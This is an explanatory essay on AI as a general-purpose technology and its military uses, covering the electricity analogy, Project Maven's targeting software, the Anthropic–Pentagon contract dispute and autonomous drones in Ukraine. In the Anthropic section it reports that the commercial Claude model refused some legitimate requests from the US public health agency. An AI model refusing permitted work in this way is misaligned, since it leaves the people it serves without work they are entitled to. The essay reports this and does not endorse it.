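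The most important military use of electricity was communication. An efficient telegraph service helped Prussia mobilise its army rapidly in 1870. Britain equipped its fleet with radio in 1900, and during the First World War it broke German codes and tracked German ships by their signals. Ding and Dafoe cite an assessment that this radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines. Electricity also improved older equipment. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central control, using electrical instruments to calculate the range.

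All this equipment needed people to maintain and repair it. In 1942 Britain created a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers to do this work for the army, and it had 158,000 members by May 1945.

Electricity also affected war by increasing what factories could produce. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when war broke out in 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end. American industry built more than 250,000 in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Governments paid for these increases, but the factories could not have produced so much without cheap electricity and the assembly methods it allowed.

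Hardly anyone foresaw this. Popular writers of the 1890s expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. In 1904 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote that radio had no military use, even though he understood electricity better than almost anyone in uniform. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888 the property of radio waves that radar depends on, but radar did not matter in war until the 1940s.

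Ding and Dafoe think the gap between strong and weak armies can last for decades after a general-purpose technology appears, though some scholars expect it to narrow because companies sell the technology to everyone. Ding and Dafoe support their view by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian army had funded electrical research, trained specialists and built excellent electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and when the First World War cut off imports, it could not make the parts it needed. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned its marching orders from unprotected messages and took 100,000 prisoners.

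To check whether Russia was just worse at everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at how it did with submarines, which appeared in the same period but have few other uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them were as good as foreign ones, so its problem was more specific than general backwardness. The test is clever, but it compares only two countries, and the submarines were partly electrical themselves. Russia also depended on Germany for their engines.

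Based on this history, Ding and Dafoe expect AI's combined effects on intelligence, communications, logistics and cyber operations to matter more than its effects on weapons. They also expect higher industrial productivity to be part of the military advantage from AI. They think a country needs many competent AI engineers more than it needs a few star researchers. They warn that the largest effects could take until the 2050s to appear, about forty years after the advances in machine learning of the early 2010s.

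The date is the weakest of these predictions. Ding and Dafoe measure the period for electricity from the industrial dynamo of the 1870s, although armies had already used the telegraph in the American Civil War. They end it when electricity had spread through most of the armed forces. Different choices would move the forecast by decades. Ding and Dafoe also say that these delays may be getting shorter. By their own account, individual uses of electricity affected the outcome of campaigns long before the whole transformation was complete, so an early and decisive military use of AI would be consistent with their theory.

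### Three tests, applied to AI

In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the usual tests for a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* Many sectors must use the technology, it must have room to keep improving, and its improvement must make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. They called this last effect innovational complementarities.

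Most inventions fail at least one test. Nearly every industry uses screws, but always to fasten things together. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of an ordinary invention. The bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, but the growth stopped once everybody had it. A general-purpose technology keeps adding to growth because each improvement starts another round of adoption and invention.

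Estimates of how widely AI is used depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a 2026 article by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, compares the main American surveys. The Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of firms used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 per cent in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms, most of which are small, whereas McKinsey mainly hears from large ones. Among workers, Gallup found at the end of 2025 that half had used AI at work but only 13 per cent used it every day.

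AI has reached most sectors, but heavy use is concentrated in a few. In May 2026, 31 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7 per cent across all sectors. A study of millions of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude found the heaviest use, relative to their numbers, among programmers and scientists. About 88 per cent of American workers are in occupations whose share of the conversations was roughly equal to or below their share of the workforce.

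Before ChatGPT was released, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) used online job postings to try to identify general-purpose technologies early, in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* Earlier methods relied on patents and hindsight, while job postings show what skills employers want when a technology is still new. They checked their method against the patent methods and then compared a set of emerging technologies. Machine learning and related data-science tools ranked as relatively likely to be general-purpose. This result only ranks candidates, and a job posting shows only that a firm wants to hire someone, which may be long before the firm benefits from the technology.

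Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated AI's potential use in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), a title that plays on the abbreviation for both general-purpose technologies and OpenAI's models. They had people and a language model judge whether AI could at least halve the time needed for each task in an occupation without lowering the quality. A language model alone would affect more than half of the tasks in about 1.8 per cent of jobs. Including software that people had built or were likely to build around such models raised the share to about 46 per cent. Most of the potential therefore depended on complementary inventions, as it had with the electric motor. Such estimates need some caution, because Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) find them very sensitive to the assumptions behind them.

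**Does it keep improving?** AI passes this test most easily. Baily and colleagues require a technology to deliver more for the same money, which is a stricter standard than better test scores because a company can raise those by spending more. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, and much of their improvement came from size. AI is also improving fast by the stricter standard. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months up to 2024. A $299 graphics chip bought in 2024 did almost sixty times as much calculation per dollar as a $349 one bought in 2007. By comparison, the price of electricity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year in the decade after 1902, and seventeen years at that rate would have given customers only a little over three times as much per dollar.

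**Does it lead to other inventions?** AI has led to many, including programming assistants, robots that take instructions in ordinary language, and agents that handle a clinic's appointments and insurance claims. The OECD's *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?* (2025) concludes that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, appears to meet all three tests. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports that the OECD found generative AI patents in more than twenty-one areas between 2000 and 2023, including 32,780 in software and 5,994 in the life and medical sciences, the next largest field listed.

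Some of the other evidence is weaker than it first appears. American patents related to AI rose by about half after 2018 and have stayed near that level since 2019, so the increase came before ChatGPT. Since 2023, about sixty public companies a quarter have mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors, which is a clear increase but still a small number.

Reorganisation is the hardest part of the third test. Baily and colleagues cite Bresnahan's later finding that firms mostly adopted the earlier kinds of AI where they had to change little else, as in companies that had been digital from the start. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot without changing its procedures is in much the same position as the mill in Taftville. AI looks like a general-purpose technology by all three tests, but firms have only begun the kind of redesign that made electricity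 so valuable.

### A stage of computing, or something separate

A technology can pass these tests and still be part of an older one. People who see AI as a further stage of computing point out that it runs on chips, data and cloud services that companies have been building for decades, and that many people encounter it inside software they already use. Baily and colleagues consider whether generative AI is just the latest form of the digital revolution. If so, its benefits may partly replace those of earlier software. Suppose productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and older digital tools provide half a percentage point of that. If their contribution fades, AI has to add half a point just to keep growth at 2 per cent.

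But a technology can depend on an older one without being part of it. Computers need electricity, yet few people would call them a late stage of electrification. Ding and Dafoe treat the transistor, invented in the 1940s, as the start of a new transformation even though it grew out of electrical engineering. AI's dependence on computers is a better reason to expect it to spread faster than electricity did, because the power companies of 1900 still had to build the grid, while most offices already have computers and an internet connection.

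People who think AI is a general-purpose technology of its own emphasise that developers train it instead of programming it, and that users ask it to do things no developer planned for. David's history of the personal computer suggests why this matters. In the 1980s general-purpose computers replaced machines built for one job, such as dedicated word processors. Firms gained flexibility but had to adapt the computers to each task, which was expensive and often went badly. If a worker can explain a task to AI in ordinary words, adapting it may cost much less, though firms still have to pay somebody to check the work and fit it into everyone else's.

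The other argument for treating AI as a separate technology is that it may improve the process of invention, as the microscope did. Baily and colleagues call such a technology an invention in the method of invention. Generative models can fill in missing parts of imperfect telescope images, and simulated copies of physical systems, called digital twins, may let drug developers do more of their research with fewer facilities. Earlier machine learning already did some of this, for example by predicting the properties of new alloys, so the question is how much generative AI adds. The OECD's *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024) also singles out AI's capacity for autonomy and self-improvement, which electricity lacked.

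A third view is that AI is more than a general-purpose technology. Das, Steffen and colleagues, in *Learning Occupational Task-Shares Dynamics for the Future of Work*, mention the argument that AI, unlike its predecessors, may cause rapid change in occupations and lasting unemployment. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the argument about growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Growth is limited because a country can use its profits to build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers to use them. If AI can do most human work, a country can also build AI workers, which can help to build more of them.

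Much of electricity's forty-year delay was the time it took engineers to redesign factories, toolmakers to redesign lathes and managers to learn new methods. AI that could do this work would be the first general-purpose technology to help install itself. Programming offers a hint of this, since programmers adapted computers to the needs of each firm. Baily and colleagues cite research by Leland Crane and Paul Soto (2026) showing that demand for programmers grew noticeably more slowly after ChatGPT came out, though slower growth is far from replacement.

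The history also suggests a limit to this view. Factory owners kept their steam plants because the plants still worked, and better advice would not have changed that decision much. The captains who resisted radio understood it well enough to see what they would lose. AI may greatly shorten delays caused by not knowing what to do, but do much less about delays caused by sunk costs or by people who stand to lose from the change. Office work has little machinery to wear out, so resistance from those people is likely to be the main obstacle there.

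### Which countries gain

Ding built a broader theory from this history in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a country's rise depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, than on nearly monopolising innovation in a few leading industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* illustrates the latter view, which is the common one, with a line from the political scientist Daniel Drezner. As Wellisz (2024) puts it in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, broad adoption across many sectors drives long-run growth and decides which nations rise.

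In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding argues that a technology makes a difference only when it reaches the people who could use it, and that almost every sector could use a general-purpose technology. In the book he argues that Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it spread machine tools and standardised manufacturing through many industries. A century later Japan led in important parts of electronics, but the United States gained more from computers because it used them more widely. In both cases he gives much of the credit to schools and universities that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

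Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies, so the theory favours the United States in AI, though not for the usual reason. He also said that political leaders are concentrating on the wrong things. His view is similar to Toner's advice to look at procurement before research, although she thought the Chinese military might turn out to be better at procurement.

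Drezner argued in 2019 that general-purpose technologies spread too easily to give anyone a lasting advantage, and Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, raised this as one possible future for military AI. Ding and Dafoe answer that electrifying an army is far harder than buying a dynamo. Russia took until 1930 to reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person. AI may be easier to get than electricity was, because a firm can rent a model over the internet without building a power station. Even if this makes access more equal, differences in skill could remain.

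Politics is a more serious problem for the theory. In 2025 *Asia Policy* published *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in which Drezner, Wei and colleagues discuss the book. Drezner's contribution is titled "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Ding's own evidence shows why politics matters, since Russia's electrical industry failed partly because the war stopped its imports. A government that controls the supply of AI chips might likewise slow diffusion in a rival country, even if that country has plenty of engineers.

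The theory also assumes that people will keep doing the work of adapting AI to each industry. If AI systems take over much of that work, having many engineers will matter less, and access to the best models and enough chips to run them will matter more. Existing equipment would still be worth keeping, as old steam plants were, but a country could no longer assume that its rivals would need a generation to train the people to replace it.

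## Project Maven: AI in American military targeting

Ding and Dafoe expected AI to matter more for improving supporting work, such as intelligence and communications, than as a weapon. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began in 2017 as one such improvement. American drones were recording far more video than analysts had time to watch, and an analyst might watch hours of empty road to see a truck pass for a few seconds. Bob Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to bring machine learning into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, in charge. An online encyclopedia entry, *Project Maven*, gives the initial funding as $70 million.

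Contractors trained image-recognition programs on drone footage to pick out people and vehicles for analysts to check. The military began using them in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December, according to a book by Katrina Manson cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties.

Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018, after protests against its involvement in AI targeting. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, stepped in. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for CSET (Probasco, 2024), counted at least 21 software and AI companies that had worked on the system Maven became, and interviews suggested there might have been 70. The programme's managers sometimes gave several companies the same task to compare their approaches. They also added and dropped suppliers as the work changed, so no single company's algorithm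 seems to have been indispensable.

### From finding objects to choosing targets

Cukor wanted to connect intelligence analysts more closely with the people who fire weapons. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters whose troops deploy at short notice, was willing to try. The team developed the Maven Smart System with Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel responsible for AI in the corps' artillery. It is a decision-support system, which is software that helps a commander or operator decide by finding, sorting or recommending, but does not fire weapons itself.

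The corps tested the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to fit the exercises. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but that by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. Some soldiers said bluntly at first that it worked badly. Later they trusted it more selectively and switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. In one case the weather had changed, and the developers adjusted the algorithm to cope with different conditions.

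The table follows a target through the process, based mainly on Probasco's description.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Brings satellite images and other sensor data together | Choose which data and algorithms to use |
| Find and identify | Highlights possible targets in images | Check each one and decide what it is |
| Select | Shows targets and friendly forces on one map | Rule out unlawful targets and rank the rest |
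| Assign and approve | Passes the request between analysts, commanders and firing units | Choose the unit and munition, and authorise the strike |
| Fire | Nothing | Fire the weapon |
| Assess | Stores reports of the damage | Examine the results |

The software saves the most time in searching images and passing requests from one person to the next. Without it, soldiers did both by hand, and the Army staff who coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images. Image recognition depends on machine learning, but ordinary office software has shared data and forwarded requests for decades. AI in the narrow sense therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

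### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's effect comes from Probasco's study, for which her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. They reported that the corps' targeting cell, with about 20 staff, could match the performance of the cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and is widely seen as the most efficient in American history.

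The result is striking, but it comes from comparing two organisations, not from a controlled test. The corps achieved it in exercises, while the 2003 cell worked in a real war against people trying to hide. Satellites, networks and ordinary computers had also improved for two decades, so some of the saving would have come without AI. The corps's count of 20 people excludes the engineers who built the software, some of whom worked beside the soldiers. Probasco focused mainly on how the Army developed the system and left out details of its use because it was still in service, so outsiders cannot easily check what matching the earlier cell's performance involved. The saving due to AI alone is probably well below a hundredfold, although even a tenfold saving would be large.

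Army leaders hope the system will let units make a thousand decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did that, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be plenty of time to dismiss an empty field, but it is very little to decide whether the people in a building are soldiers.

### Maven in use

The system spread quickly after 2022. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licences. A senior official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than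 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, began between the dates of the January and September figures. Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote in March that AI tools could cut work that used to take hours or even days to seconds, while people would always make the final decision to shoot. Both men were describing their own side's success. Nobody knows how many targets the same forces would have struck without Maven, and Stanley gave no error rate with the total.

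The most detailed account of a possible error concerns the October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

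If Barakat's account is right, the image recognition correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. Software that finds more vehicles gives commanders more decisions to make about who is inside, and can leave them less time for each.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia and found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which increased after the system was introduced. It is unclear whether Maven caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it and other parts of the campaign may have changed at the same time. The increase is still a reason to doubt that better detection alone makes strikes safer.

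Language models came later than image recognition. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By spring 2025 American forces were using chatbot-style tools to analyse intelligence during deployments, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025). Image recognition finds objects in pictures, while a language model can summarise reports or draft several possible plans for a commander. It can therefore help with work that requires judgement, where mistakes are harder to notice.

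### What limits a decision-support system

Toner returned to military AI in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a guide for commanders that groups the risks of decision-support systems under scope, data and the interaction between people and machines.

A system's scope is the range of situations and tasks it can handle. Current systems tend to fail in places that differ from their training data. A program trained to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston, for example, may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Some questions also have no certain answer. Tossing a fair coin many times can show that it lands heads half the time, but not how the next toss will land. An enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way, and more computing power will not remove that uncertainty.

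Data is a particular problem in war because the enemy tries to spoil it. Some opponents hide better than others, and some plant false information. Rare events also leave few examples to learn from. Someone trying to predict uprisings has a few hundred past cases at most, while weather forecasters have huge amounts of accurate data on exactly what they want to predict and still cannot forecast much more than a week ahead.

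The third group of risks comes from how people use these systems. People often accept a computer's recommendation even when their own senses contradict it. Researchers have documented this tendency, known as automation bias, among operators of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems. Language models can make it worse by inventing plausible reasons for their recommendations, which tend to match what the user already expects. In experiments, such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Organisations also make mistakes, such as cutting staff because a tool looks easy to use. Probasco and colleagues suggest that anyone who uses these systems in lethal operations should have to pass an exam, and that units should record errors as they already record accidents.

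The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that only recommend targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. It would not apply to Toner's example of the operator who presses "OK" every time, because a person formally makes each decision.

These limits also support Toner's argument about counting. An artillery shell explodes in Germany much as it does in Texas, so the number of shells an army has helps indicate what it can do. Maven's usefulness depends on the terrain, the available data and its users' skill, so whether an army has it, or even how many accounts the army has issued, is a fairly poor guide to what that army can do.

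### Upgrade or new capability?

People who see Maven as an upgrade can point out that the corps follows the same steps and needs the same approvals as before. Patriot and Aegis could already engage incoming missiles automatically in the 1980s, so automation in this area is not new. The Maven Smart System improved in 90-day cycles, and nobody could name the day it became a different kind of system. Probasco thought building it was perhaps more an organisational feat than a technical one. Cukor said, "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition", which is similar to Toner's complaint about people who treat AI as a widget.

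The argument that AI targeting is a new capability starts with staffing. If a good targeting cell needs 2,000 people, even a rich country will have very few of them. If it needs 20, the same 2,000 people could staff a hundred cells, and a much smaller army could have one. Speed matters in a similar way. Suppose a missile launcher stops for half an hour, fires and moves on. An army that takes two hours to approve a strike will always miss it, and cutting the time to one hour makes no difference. If approval takes twenty minutes, the army can hit the launcher before it moves. Software that improves by the same small amount in every cycle can therefore give an army a new capability once approval takes less than half an hour.

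The second argument is better, but Maven speeds up only part of the work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units with faster targeting will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Planned air strikes still run on a 72-hour cycle, and much of the data needed to shorten it sits in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets kept by individual units. Stanley told the same September conference that the military was very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains. Another official said that computing power was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because it cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Like the factories that replaced a steam engine with one electric motor, the military will get the full benefit only when it changes the rest of the system.

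Ukraine, Israel and China have also developed or tested decision-support systems, though the Americans may use theirs better or on a larger scale.

### Anthropic and the question of trust

Maven's managers could replace one image-recognition company with another. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether it could also replace the maker of a leading language model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of Claude. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help the Pentagon use AI. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions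 but kept those two, partly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (as the secretary of defense is now called), met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he could choose from many other suppliers. He gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep hostile suppliers out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential rather than as a danger to national security, and use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make the company provide it without the restrictions.

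Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Both allowed the military up to six months to switch to alternatives. The Pentagon had other suppliers but could not replace Anthropic immediately. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported that Claude remained in use in the conflict with Iran in the meantime.

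The Pentagon justified the designation in a four-page memo by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The evidence in the California case contradicted this. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military types into it. To change Claude, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it. Anthropic therefore has less control over a model on the Pentagon's own systems than suppliers have over many ordinary programs, which they can update after delivery.

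But Toner pointed out that engineers learn what a model does only by testing it. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of people and other models, but a buyer can still be surprised. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Nothing suggested that the refusals were deliberate, but the agency had bought a product with behaviour it did not want.

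The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard the case. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust Anthropic. The court said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its views.

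The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the second law. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas, writing for the majority, found the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk covered by the law. He also wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United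 States Department of War*.

A supplier can influence a model without secret access to the Pentagon's computers, because it decides how to train each new version. This is a reasonable cause for concern about keeping Claude in military systems. But every company that sells the Pentagon a model has the same influence, so it cannot explain why Anthropic deserved the label and its competitors did not. The difference is how much the Pentagon trusts each company. If the ruling stands, buying a model will be less like buying a spreadsheet program and more like hiring a contractor, because the supplier's intentions will matter as well as the quality of its work.

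The government's behaviour made its distrust of Anthropic harder to believe. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

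On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

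## Drones in Ukraine: when automation becomes autonomy

Maven leaves the decision to fire to a person. In Ukraine, both armies have had a reason to hand part of that decision to software, because a pilot who loses the radio link to a drone can no longer control it.

Many of the attack drones near the front are small first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches video from a camera on the drone, steers by radio and crashes the drone and its explosive charge into a soldier, a vehicle or a trench. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the signal can lag by two or three seconds, long enough for a truck to have moved. Hills and buildings also block the radio, and the enemy jams it.

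A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so its receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's commands. Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in about ten seconds, but the pilot has to aim during that time.

"Last-mile" software deals with those ten seconds. The pilot finds a target from outside the jammer's range and selects it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module for this with a camera and a computer board. It costs about $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, flipping one switch put a red square around a moving truck and handed control to the software.

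In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the reporter Kollen Post compares drones' target tracking to the focus tracking on a decent camera and calls it "not exactly a technological revolution". The difficult part is tracking the target continuously. A simple tracker follows a patch of pixels and may lose a truck that drives into shadow, while a better-trained one still recognises it as the same truck.

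### How much the software helps

| Who gave the figure | Hit rate without the software | Hit rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | – |
| CSIS's overall estimate | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| The Fourth Law's founder, on one brigade using its products | 20% | 80% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. CSIS relied on interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers, and some of the manufacturers sell the software. The founder of The Fourth Law called the brigade's results preliminary. Other publications, including *Engines of war*, repeat the CSIS range but do not independently confirm it. Units may also have given their first modules to good crews or used them in suitable conditions. A hit means reaching the target within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a tank may be damaged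 but not destroyed.

The software's hit rate is at most about twice that of the best pilots. Its larger effect is to let an ordinary soldier do better than an expert. CSIS reports that people can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

The software module could be worth buying even if the manufacturers are exaggerating these figures badly. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the module adds $70. If 15 per cent of drones hit their targets without the module, each hit costs about $3,300. If 75 per cent hit with it, each hit costs $760. But the module pays for itself as soon as it raises the hit rate from 15 to just over 17 per cent.

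Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS fellow, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If the half with AI guidance hit 75 per cent of the time and the rest 15 per cent, the average would be 45 per cent, three times the old rate. It is unclear whether Ukraine met its purchasing target. Post described last-mile targeting as fairly standard on FPV drones, although Bondar told him she suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI. By late 2026 the technology was common, but there seems to be no reliable count of the drones that use it.

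### A drone with no antenna

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that software on the drone chose what to hit. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence, which The New York Times first reported.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model with wings, flying in a group of about six. None was transmitting. Wreckage from the attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. It also contained Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars, loaded with pictures of the terrain to help the drones stay on course. Investigators who examined the code said it showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. They think an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and the software picked out something there,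 such as a propane tank.

The missing antenna proves only that nobody was steering the drone. A cruise missile can also follow stored pictures to a fixed point, and few people would say that it chooses its target. The case for autonomy therefore depends on the drone's code, which Ukrainian officials described to the reporters. Their account is plausible and detailed, but it comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

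If they are right, the step from last-mile guidance was technically small. Much like an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's module, the Molniya needed a camera and a cheap computer. It also needed software that recognises a type of object without a pilot pointing to one. Before this attack, Post had written that full autonomy was "well out of reach" and likely to stay there. His reasons included that drones could not carry enough computing power, and that software could tell a tank from a person but, as Bondar put it, could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

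Russia did not need to solve that second problem to attack a petrol station. The reliability an autonomous weapon needs depends on how much its user minds killing the wrong people. Post thought Ukraine had no chance of soon letting its long-range drones select their own targets, because the drones spend so long flying over Russian civilians.

A larger attack followed on 2 December, when Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones at Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, blamed the scattered pattern of damage on autonomous targeting, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). He said that Kyiv had separate systems for jamming satellite navigation and radio control, which left the drones to find targets themselves. He made this assessment on the day of the attack,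 and drones that are simply off course can cause much the same damage.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, also reports that the drones used autonomous guidance. Russia began developing these systems in 2023. They run on parts such as the Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer popular with hobbyists, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin argues that Russia made these attacks in daylight partly to calibrate the software and to judge the results from videos residents posted.

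### What counts as choosing a target

Weapons that fire without a person choosing each target are much older than these drones. A land mine explodes under whoever steps on it. The Aegis air-defence system on American warships, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, has an automatic mode because a crew facing several missiles at once may have no time to respond. On The Cognitive Revolution, Toner called Aegis "essentially" an autonomous weapon and pointed out that it does not use deep learning, the method behind most current AI.

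CSIS quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. United Nations negotiators also focused on who selects the target. But people can select a target more or less precisely, which complicates this criterion.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What happens without a person |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with last-mile software | One particular vehicle | The drone steers itself into it |
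| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, as investigators describe it | A petrol station | Software picks an object there |
| Long-range drone over Kyiv, as Beskrestnov describes it | A target that jamming may put out of reach | Software looks for another |
| Aegis in automatic mode | When to switch it on | The system fires at incoming missiles |
| Land mine | Where to bury it | It explodes under anyone who steps on it |

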